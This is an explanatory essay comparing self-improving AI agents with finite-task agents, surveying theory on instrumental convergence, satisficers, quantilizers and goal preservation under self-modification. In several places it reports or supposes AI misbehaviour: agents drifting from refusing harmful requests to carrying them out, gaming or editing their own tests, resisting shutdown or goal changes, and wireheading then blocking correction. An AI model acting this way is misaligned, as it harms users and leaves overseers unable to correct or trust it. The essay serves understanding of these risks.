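# AI agents with a standing goal of self-improvement, compared with agents that run finite tasks

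## Agents that run finite tasks and agents that keep improving themselves

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model reads an instruction, chooses a step such as running a program or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours and without anyone approving each step. The code, prompts, tools and memory around the model make up the agent's scaffold. Most agents get a task that ends, such as booking a flight, repairing a bug or summarising documents. Others are told to keep improving themselves, and some of these can change the files, code or even numerical weights that determine how they behave. Such an agent may behave differently a few days after a supervisor checks it.

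A programmer tells an agent to make a failing test for invoice totals pass without editing anything outside the billing folder. The agent runs the test, finds a function that rounds too early, moves the rounding, runs the test again and stops. The next day the programmer tells the same model, with the same tools, to keep making itself a better programming agent. The agent reads the logs of its past jobs, finds that it often submitted patches without running the tests, and adds a line to its own instructions requiring a test run. Then it finds that its search tool is slow and rewrites it. There will always be another weakness to find, and the instruction doesn't define a point at which the agent is finished.

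A task agent has a goal with a stated scope and an end, after which it stops. A standing self-improver has the continuing goal of improving itself, and no state counts as finished. A self-edit is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights. The version of the agent that exists after a self-edit is its successor.

In that example, the agent's goal stopped having an end overnight, and the agent began to repair itself. Either change can happen without the other. An agent that watches a server indefinitely has a goal with no end but never needs to alter itself. An agent with one hour to fix a test may write itself a new tool along the way. So when an agent with a standing goal of self-improvement misbehaves, the cause might be the endless goal, the self-editing, or the combination of the two.

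### What it means for a goal to be bounded

"Finite" can refer to several limits. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, uses "task" only for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. An end condition and a limit on side effects are worth counting as two more limits. The invoice job has some of these five limits but not all.

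| Limit | What it settles | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| End condition | Which state counts as done, and how the agent can tell | The test passes |
| Time | When work stops regardless | Nothing stated |
| Scope | Which part of the world the goal concerns | One test in one project |
| Effort | How much computing, money or how many attempts the agent may spend | Nothing stated |
| Permitted side effects | What else may change along the way | No edits outside the billing folder; no rule about the network or shared databases |

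The programmer probably thought of this as a finite task, but two of the limits are missing and a third is incomplete. This usually does no harm, because the fix is easy and the agent stops early, but it matters when the fix is hard.

*The advantage of not being open-ended*, an essay on designing safe AI systems, recommends giving a computer both a finite budget of some resource and completion criteria that it can always check. A task can have one without the other. "Write the best poem you can in ten minutes" has a time limit but no test of success, while "Find a proof of this conjecture" has a test of success but may run forever because it has no limit.

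Arbital's example is the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which is ordered to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and has a top score that looks easy to reach, but it sets no limit on effort. If the broomstick picks whatever plan has the highest expected score, it will always prefer more effort to less, because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full (its camera might be faulty), and one more bucket always raises the probability by some tiny amount.

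A different decision rule fixes this. The broomstick accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. The rule still allows it to flood the workshop, because a flood also fills the cauldron. It also doesn't restrict what happens elsewhere or after one o'clock, so something other than this rule has to limit side effects.

Arbital points out that a system with a bounded goal may contain a part with an unbounded one, such as a routine that improves memory efficiency as far as possible. Conversely, a standing self-improver might have no end condition but tight limits on time, effort and scope, for example if it gets an hour of computing a night and may edit only its notes. Calling an agent "bounded" is therefore unclear unless one says in which respect.

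### What an agent can edit

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a study of how self-improving agents go wrong, sort the editable parts into model, memory, tools and workflow. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, use nearly the same division but group memory with the agent's prompts. Put together, and with one kind of prompt singled out, the list runs as follows:

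- The self-description file, a text file that tells the agent who it is and how to act. The scaffold loads it at each session, so one altered sentence can affect everything the agent does afterwards.
- Memory: records of earlier jobs and lessons drawn from them, which the agent consults when a new job looks similar.
- Tools: programs that the agent writes, or downloads from a public source, and keeps for reuse.
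- Workflow: the order in which steps happen, or the division of work among several models.
- Weights: the numbers inside the model that store what it learned in training. An agent can change them by training on material it has produced, or in a few recent experiments by altering the numbers directly.

A person can read everything on this list except the weights, though they may not be able to predict the effect of a changed line by reading it. Weights are millions or billions of numbers, so a reviewer mostly has to test the altered model to learn what changed. An agent that runs on a model rented from a company over the internet usually can't access the weights.

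Gao and colleagues count an edit as a self-edit only if it has a persistent effect on how the agent acts. The change must also come from the agent's own experience, and the agent must have some means of starting the learning itself. A reminder that the agent writes for the current job and then discards does not qualify.

Both works describe the process with the same update rule. In the notation of Shao and colleagues it reads:

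θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the current version of the agent, meaning all its editable parts. τᵢ is the record of what it did on job i, and rᵢ is the feedback, which might be a test result, a customer's rating or the agent's own critique. The function f turns these into the next version. In the programming example, θ includes the agent's instructions, τ is the log of patches submitted without tests, r is the list of patches that failed, and f adds one line to the instructions.

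Each version of the agent starts from the one before it, so a mistake in version three carries over to version four. The designer looks for a rule f that maximizes the total score over all the jobs, where the score usually measures performance. If the agent becomes less cautious but its score holds steady, the total doesn't reflect the change. A designer who cares about caution has to include it in the score or check for it separately.

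### The cycle of improvement

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process represented by the function f into four stages. The system first diagnoses a limitation in its behaviour or its way of learning. It then proposes one or more changes. Next, it evaluates them against acceptance criteria, which should include a check that other abilities have not suffered. Finally, it implements the accepted changes, and the result carries over into the next cycle.

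They illustrate this with a coding agent that, much like the invented agent above, keeps submitting untested patches. In the simplest variant, the agent drafts a new instruction to run tests before submitting, tries it on coding problems reserved for such trials, and keeps it. This changes how the agent works but not how it learns.

In another variant, the agent changes the rule that selects past attempts for training so that more corrected examples of missed tests are included. This edit affects how later versions learn but leaves the procedure for devising such rules unchanged.

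The recursive variant goes after that procedure. Until now the agent had looked at counts of failures and proposed a single new selection rule; it replaces this with a search over several candidate rules. To evaluate the replacement it has to run whole trial cycles and compare the agents that come out. If the change passes, every later round of improvement uses the new procedure. The agent has revised its improvement mechanism, the part of the system that proposes, tests and accepts self-edits. Pu and colleagues count a system as recursively self-improving only if it both revises this machinery and goes on to use the revised form. Two equations give their version:

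hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where the settings Bₜ govern the learning process A

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

In the first rule, the agent's way of acting, h, changes in response to new experience E, but f stays fixed. In the second, the procedure U takes the current settings, the newly updated way of acting and feedback F, and returns new settings and a new U to replace itself.

Many systems that sound recursive don't go this far. Promptbreeder, a 2023 research system, evolves both the prompts used to do a task and the prompts used to rewrite them, but a fixed outer procedure controls how the rewriting prompts change.

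In all three coding variants, the designer chose to keep the objective, the acceptance criteria and the budget outside the agent's control. If an agent can revise the criteria it uses to judge its proposals, its score may rise only because the test got easier.

### Drift, breakage and value change

Self-edits can go wrong in different ways that need different remedies. One is drift, in which many small changes add up to a departure from authorised behaviour. Shao and colleagues had two models train themselves for 200 steps on coding problems the models had set, and measured every ten steps how often the models answered harmful requests safely. The rate fell cumulatively over the run. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one could have approved every version.

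Breakage is the loss of a capability, a safeguard or the means of repair. Suppose the programming agent rewrites its file-editing tool and introduces a syntax error. It then needs a working editor to fix the broken one. The obvious solution is to restore an earlier version (a rollback), provided that the agent could not have edited that version or the program that restores it.

Value change is a change in what the agent pursues or treats as forbidden, and it can be gradual or sudden. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings. It begins to offer refunds to customers who never asked. The agent may now be pursuing ratings at the shop's expense, or it may only be following a bad rule of thumb. The refunds look the same in either case, and the agent's scores may look excellent.

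Drift, breakage and value change overlap. One computer-using agent in the same study refused harmful instructions before it trained itself and carried them out afterwards. This could be a broken safeguard or a change in what the agent treats as forbidden, and the observed behaviour doesn't show which. The distinction is still useful because each category requires different evidence. Drift requires a long baseline, breakage requires a working recovery path, and value change requires a test where the right action differs from the high-scoring one.

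### Improvement as a goal and as a means

The standing self-improver has self-improvement as its final goal. A task agent may also improve itself, but as an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps with something else. If the agent fixing the invoice test lacks a tool for comparing decimal numbers, writing one is a sensible step. Once the test passes, the agent has no further reason to write tools for that job.

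Ending a task stops the work but doesn't undo the agent's self-edits. The tool and the note the agent saved about rounding errors may both stay on disk, so the next job starts with them. The update rule runs over a sequence of jobs, each of which can be finite. A long enough sequence with a shared memory can change an agent as much as an instruction to improve would, even if nobody asked for the change.

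An instruction to improve is meaningless until somebody supplies a measure of "better". In practice this is a proxy, such as tests passed, ratings received or problems solved, which can rise without giving people more of what they want. An agent with a standing goal of self-improvement keeps trying to raise that score after the useful gains have run out, whereas a task agent has a point at which it can stop.

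### What exists in late 2026

Some AI agents can already edit themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) names two research systems from 2025: the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, and SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. In the preprint the article covers, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model of 27 billion weights access to those weights and let it alter them without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and by 26 November the newspaper had found no independent replication. Outside the laboratory, personal assistants such as the open-source OpenClaw keep a self-description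 file and memory that the agent can rewrite between conversations.

Whether AI companies have "recursive self-improvement" depends on how they define it. Mint reported in September 2026 that some companies use the phrase for any feedback from AI on improving models, while others use it only for AI that pursues that aim fully autonomously. Under the looser definition, it has gone on for years, since engineers already used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

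No developer has confirmed a self-improving system in the strict sense, one that builds its successors without people. Anthropic says that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's model research, but under human supervision. The best outside assessment so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of models as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot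 yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to a system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rating describes the model's capability and does not mean that the model has built a successor.

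If a laboratory did use AI agents to develop each new model, no single agent would need a standing goal of self-improvement. Each could have a finite job, such as running an experiment or speeding up a piece of training code, and stop when it was done. The company would have the standing goal, and it would keep producing new models with no set end point.

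## What theory says a finite goal does and does not limit

Most theory about goals and their side effects predates language-model agents and concerns an idealised agent. This agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. No deployed agent works exactly like this, but the idealisation helps show what a goal would lead to if a very capable agent pursued only that goal.

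### Why an open-ended goal leads to more than it asks for

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire money, which would pay for chess books and tutors, and extra computers, which would allow a deeper search. Nothing in its utility function counts against stealing them. If its owners made it play checkers as well, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist that change.

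The robot does the work of improving its search algorithm once and benefits for as long as it runs. The longer it expects to run, the more reason it has to improve itself.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word for such tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an urge, and he points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

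Bostrom also notes that an agent may not try to get smarter if it can rely on good advice, because intelligence takes time and computing power. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value its own enhancement very highly in one special case, when its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence.

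However, limiting the scope of a goal doesn't limit the means an agent could use to pursue it. Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region of space. It could still gather resources from everywhere else, either to compute better uses for its region or to build defences around it.

### When more power isn't worth the trouble

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. Power or intelligence might well be useful to have, but it doesn't follow that pursuing them is rational, because the pursuit has drawbacks and may fail. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few people try to become billionaires. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If Sia stopped to hoard resources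 or redesign its own mind, the milk would arrive later.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that Gallow picked a convenient goal. Gallow therefore treats Sia's goals as unknown. A function D gives each possible world W a number for how well that world satisfies Sia's desires, and Gallow draws these numbers at random. Every world has the same expected value, results above and below that value are equally likely, and the number for one world carries no information about any other. Sia then picks the act A with the highest expected utility:

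EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does A. Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering the plants.

Some biases appear in choices among three or more acts, or in a series of choices. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If the D values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √Σ P_A(W)². This quantity is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. The certain act's expected utility is therefore more often very high or very low, so the certain act is more often the best option.

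Sia also leans towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave more choices open. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait and pick one of four others later. If all five values come from the same distribution, today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the best, so Sia usually waits.

A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival or power. Gallow describes a game of Russian roulette in which a player who survives gets to choose again, while the safe option ends the game. If Sia's desires are random, it will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow also thinks Sia might leave more to chance by improving its own mind, since it can't know what it will choose afterwards.

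Other philosophers have questioned different steps. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis must explain what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the two leading kinds of explanation don't support the dangerous version. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, much as states seek power without destroying every rival.

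Gallow's result counts strongly against the claim that a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would probably cause catastrophe. It counts less against warnings about particular goals, because developers don't choose an agent's goals at random from all possible ones. Gallow accepts the random choice only for the sake of argument and calls for empirical work on what goals AI systems will have. The chess robot's goal is to accumulate something without limit, and Omohundro's reasoning still applies to that goal whenever acquiring extra resources adds more than it uses up.

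The convergence thesis isn't needed to predict that a standing self-improver will try to improve itself, since its operator has told it to. The thesis matters for predicting whether the agent will also seek money and computers or resist being shut down. That depends on what the agent would have to give up to do these things and how much they would add to its score.

### The case for finite tasks

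If open-ended goals create these incentives, an obvious response is to use goals that end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, is the main advocate of studying task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level). According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the idea, such a system follows a series of human orders, each of which it can fulfil with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls this a genie, in contrast with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can query its user before and during a job if it detects that an order is ambiguous.

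A system that does limited jobs may need only limited abilities. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* describes the policy of limiting abilities as "don't run the search", rather than making sure the search returns the right answer. For example, a system that never looks for ways to influence its operator doesn't need a filter that catches manipulative messages.

He also sees obstacles. Greater ability helps with so many subproblems that designers would have to remove the incentive to gain it throughout the system. If they leave out a particular ability, the system can often derive it from more general ones. Arbital uses "taskishness" to mean that an AI tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation.

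Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building systems that don't pursue goals at all, which he called tool AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It scores possible routes and displays the results, and a person decides whether to drive. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that agent-like AGI was dangerous but thought developers didn't need to build it.

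The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed comprehensive AI services, in which people would have many specialised systems instead of one general agent. Each system would take a problem, use the resources its operators assign, deliver an answer and finish. A broad enough collection of services could do whatever a general agent could do, including developing new services.

AI research can also consist of finite jobs, such as proposing a design, collecting data, running the training and testing the result, and AI systems could do each of these. Better systems then make the next round of research faster. Drexler claims that this gives open-ended improvement without any agent that improves itself. If twelve successive jobs each make training 2% more efficient, the total gain is about 27% (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27), and by then every system that did the work has stopped.

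Drexler means this to be reassuring, because people can inspect the product of each job before starting the next, and no system needs long-range goals. But a reviewer who approves jobs one at a time may never consider what the whole series will lead to.

### Why a tool might become an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued against relying on tool AI in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a person asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most powerful, so for almost any goal, an excellent plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might involve copying the software into an agent design, or leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

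Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about whether an instruction to stop would prevent this. One argued that a tool told to do a finite job "and stop" wouldn't create an agent with the same goal, because that agent would not stop. A reply pointed out that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan may still turn it into an agent once somebody carries it out. Another commenter saw no problem to solve, arguing that Google Maps doesn't give directions to one place when somebody asks the way to another.

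Armstrong's argument depends on the range of plans a system can propose. Google Maps searches only routes, and no route turns it into an agent. A language model that writes plans in ordinary words can propose almost anything, including plans that give it more control, and these may rank highly unless the score penalizes them. A person still has to carry out the plan, which is a safeguard if that person understands it.

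One commenter gave an example of a finite job that damages the machine doing it. The machine has one module for type A problems and another for type B problems. Its owner asks it to solve a type A problem as cheaply as possible, so it sells the type B module on eBay to reduce the cost. The next day the owner may have a type B problem, and the machine no longer has the module for it. This breakage happened because the goal covered only one job.

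Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that companies will prefer systems that act directly, because tools are slow and expensive, since a person has to read every answer and act on it. Agents should also become more capable than tools because they can choose what data to learn from and how to use their computing time. Even a system that only answers questions could cause trouble, for instance by manipulating users into asking easy ones or by changing the world to make it easier to predict.

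Companies went on to build agents, which supports Gwern's view of the economics but doesn't show that tools are unsafe or would turn themselves into agents.

### Why an agent may not stop when it has finished

Bostrom gives the example of an agent with a very small goal, "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, the agent can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks.

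Suppose, for example, that an agent scores 1 if it has made at least 100 satisfactory items and 0 otherwise, and it is 99% sure that it has made them. If something is wrong, a check has a 90% chance of finding the problem, and the agent can then fix it. Each check therefore cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was.

| Check | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after | Gain in expected score |
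|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.000009 |

All possible checks together can add only 0.01 to the expected score. But each check adds something, so if checking has no downside, the agent never stops.

Now suppose that each check costs the agent 0.0005. The first two checks gain more than that and the third gains less, so it stops after two. Its stopping rule is to check again only while

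0.9 × (chance of failure) > cost of a check

The agent may be able to change either side of this inequality. If it writes a tool that cuts the cost to 0.00005, a third check becomes worthwhile. If all its checks rely on the same faulty camera, repeating them won't help, but building a second camera might.

An agent has a reason to avoid side effects only if they lower its own score. If each check slows down a database that hundreds of people use, the agent has no reason to check less often unless the designer has included the slowdown in the score. Some designs subtract a penalty for side effects, so that the total score is U = u − μR, where u is the score for the job, R measures the agent's impact on the world and μ sets how much impact counts. The job score needs a maximum, because otherwise a high enough job score could outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

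By contrast, suppose an agent scores 1 for every item it makes, with no maximum. It makes 100 items an hour. A self-edit would make it 1% faster, but the agent would make nothing during the ten hours the edit takes. Over T hours the agent makes 100T items without the edit and 101(T − 10) with it, so the edit increases total output if the agent will run for more than 1,010 hours. If it will run indefinitely, the edit is always worth making, and so is every later edit with a similar delay and speedup. A deadline of 500 hours would remove this reason for the edit even though the score still has no maximum.

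By contrast, once the agent with the 100-item goal is 99% sure of success, no self-edit can add more than 0.01 to its expected score, so even a small drawback can make further improvement pointless. Experiments are needed to show whether language models respond to a maximum score in this way, and researchers have begun to run them by training models with bounded rewards.

### Agents that settle for good enough

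A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough, without looking for the best one. The broomstick that settles for an expected score of 0.95 is one example. With that threshold, an agent that is 99% sure it has its 100 items can stop immediately. But it may also keep checking forever, because that plan meets the threshold too and the rule doesn't limit effort.

Self-editing adds another difficulty. Suppose the agent can either do the job directly, with an expected score of 0.97, or build a successor that maximises the score, with an expected score of 0.999. Both plans pass, so the agent may adopt whichever its search finds first. Handing the job to a maximiser is a simple plan that would work for many jobs, so a search might find it early.

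Armstrong's post on tools mentions a stronger slogan, "satisficers want to become maximisers". This is too strong for the simple satisficer described here, because its rule gives it no reason to prefer or avoid a maximising successor.

### Agents that pick at random from good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, which limits how hard an agent searches for unusual plans. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. When q = 1, it imitates the trusted source, and as q approaches zero, it behaves increasingly like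 a maximiser.

A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This gives a bound on any harm that one can measure with a number of zero or more:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose a careful person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which destroys all the backups. If destroying the backups counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, the base harm is 0.001. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, and its expected harm is at most 0.01. It reaches that bound if the destructive plan is among the 100, because it then picks that plan one time in 100. A maximiser would pick the destructive plan every time if it had the highest score.

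The main attraction of a quantilizer is that its designer doesn't have to know which plans are dangerous, only that a careful person would rarely choose them. But this also means that the base distribution limits how safe a quantilizer can be.

The bound applies to each decision separately. If each self-edit has a base harm of 0.001 and a bound of 0.01, the bound on the total is 0.1 after ten edits and 1 after a hundred. When harm stands for the probability of a disaster, a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. If the actual risk is 0.01 per edit and the edits are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred edits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For the careful person, whose risk is 0.001 per edit, it would be about 10%. A task agent that makes five lasting decisions and then stops has a total bound of 0.05.

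Harm from a combination of edits is harder to control. Suppose one edit moves the backups into a temporary folder, and a later edit empties all temporary folders. A careful person would make both edits in perhaps one case in 10,000. The quantilizer can make each choice up to ten times as likely, so the bound for the pair is one in 100. With three edits, the combined factor would be 1,000. Drift can cause this kind of harm.

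These calculations also assume that the careful person's risk is the same for every edit. After fifty self-edits, the agent may be in a state that no careful person would have produced, and there may be no record of what careful people do in that situation. An edit could also change q, replace the base distribution or remove the quantilizer.

### What "improve yourself" leaves out

A maximiser, a satisficer and a quantilizer all need a number by which to compare plans. That number is easy to define for the goal of making 100 items, but the instruction to improve yourself doesn't provide one. Suppose an agent is considering two self-edits. With edit A, it would solve 70 of 100 coding problems and make no unauthorised changes to files. With edit B, it would solve 80 but make five unauthorised changes. If only solved problems count, B is better. If each unauthorised change deducts three points,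 A is better, by 70 to 65. Both scoring rules are reasonable measures of a better coding agent.

The agent may be able to edit whatever measure of success the operator chooses. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, returns to the chess robot, which counts its wins in a register, a small piece of computer memory. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number directly and never play chess. Omohundro's solution is to define the goal by what should happen in the world instead of by the register.

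This is fairly clear for chess, because other people can observe a win. It is harder for self-improvement. Calling an agent better means judging how well it will do on jobs it hasn't done yet, so in practice the operator uses a test score. The test and its scoring program are files that the agent may have permission to change.

Whether an agent has reason to make its own test easier depends largely on how it evaluates the change. If it uses its current standard, it can see that an easier test wouldn't help it solve more problems, so it has no reason to adopt one. But if its goal is to get the highest score on whatever test is in use, making the test easier is an effective way to achieve that goal.

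A designer can store the test where the agent can't edit it. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would stop a powerful system, because it would treat them as problems to solve and might build another agent to do what it couldn't do itself. Ordinary file permissions may well be enough to stop weaker agents.

Even a test that the agent can't change is only a proxy for what people want. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that some gap between the two is unavoidable, because developers can't express their intentions perfectly in a formula and training never satisfies the formula perfectly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or machines optimise for it. The gap may do little damage when optimisation is weak, but as optimisation gets stronger, the score may keep rising while the real result gets worse, and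 developers can't know in advance where this will begin. Maier and colleagues consider this the plausible default, though not certain for every system, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

Suppose an agent can make 1,000 possible edits to itself. 999 of them make it slightly better and raise its score by up to five points. The other exploits a bug in the scoring program and raises the score by 100 points. An agent that tries ten different edits at random and keeps the best has a 1% chance of choosing the exploit, while an agent that tries all of them will certainly choose it. An agent with a standing goal of self-improvement has no reason to stop after ten, so it will probably find the bug eventually unless somebody fixes it first.

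An operator could instead tell the agent to score 90% on a set of 200 hidden problems within ten hours, editing only its notes, and then stop. The agent would be a task agent, even though its task is to improve itself.

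## What theory says about goals surviving self-modification

An agent that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite its goals, but Omohundro argued that it usually won't, because it judges the change by the goals it already has. His chess robot would resist playing checkers for the same reason. If he is right, an agent could edit itself thousands of times and still pursue the goals its designers gave it, and a standing self-improver would be no more prone to value change than a task agent.

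The argument holds mathematically for an idealised agent, but the proofs rely on assumptions that real agents may not meet. Some of those assumptions matter more the longer an agent edits itself.

### Rewrites that the present goal has to approve

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved one version. His agent has a policy, which is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far (the history) and returns the next action. Each time the agent acts, it also picks the policy it will use next, which may be the same one. The value of a policy π after a history h is

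v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history, a′ is the action that π selects, and π′ is the policy that π selects to follow it. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point of utility one step ahead is worth 0.9 now, and one two steps ahead is worth 0.81. The same u scores every step, whatever policy the agent adopts.

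Hibbard showed that an agent which always picks the best pair of action and next policy will never change its policy. A strictly better policy would have to do better after at least one possible observation, but the current policy already picks the best action and next policy after every observation.

The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant and that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better, which Hibbard thinks is reasonable because self-modification takes effort. The agent can still learn, since updating forecasts from past observations is part of following a single policy.

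*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a design that enforces a similar rule. A Gödel machine works on its problem while searching for proofs about its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its utility function, and what its designers know of the environment. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that making the rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone, which includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. It can replace its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better as measured by the old one.

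The same rule applies to finite and open-ended jobs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has a fixed time to find a short round trip through a network and gets its only reward at the end.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss some improvements, because a real machine has limited time to search and because, as Kurt Gödel proved, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His example of a machine whose job is to repeat one simple action forever as fast as possible is more worrying for oversight. Such a machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is an improvement by the machine's own utility function, but an owner who later wanted to give it a different job would consider it damage.

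### Three ways to judge a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Each action in their model combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step. They judge each agent by its initial utility function, u₁, which they assume captures what the designers want.

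In their example, a chess agent types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug allows it to type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that add up the expected value Q of an action differently:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γ V(h, π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ(h) + γ V(h, π)]
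- Realistic: Q = E[uₜ(h) + γ V(h, πₜ₊₁)]

E is the average over possible outcomes, and h is now the history including this action and its result. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₜ₊₁ is the one the action installs. V is the value of everything that follows, calculated the same way, assuming that later actions come from either the present policy π or the successor's policy πₜ₊₁. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use uₜ throughout.

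With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing properly. Its successor gets full utility whatever it does, but earns only 0.1 per step by the agent's original utility function.

| Agent | Utility function used for the future | Policy expected to act | Value of playing on | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
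| Hedonistic | Successor's | Present | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Successor's | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy scores higher by its own measure. Afterwards it only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. In the worst case it pursues only its own survival, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to shutdown, and they leave open what determines which outcome occurs.

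The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as it does now whether or not it makes the edit. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid the edit, and it may damage itself by accident. A coding agent makes this kind of mistake when it tidies a folder and deletes its own instruction file without knowing what the file is for.

The realistic agent predicts that its successor will play badly and judges that play by its current standard. It gets 0.5 for the current step and 0.9 × 1 for everything afterwards, so it leaves the bug alone.

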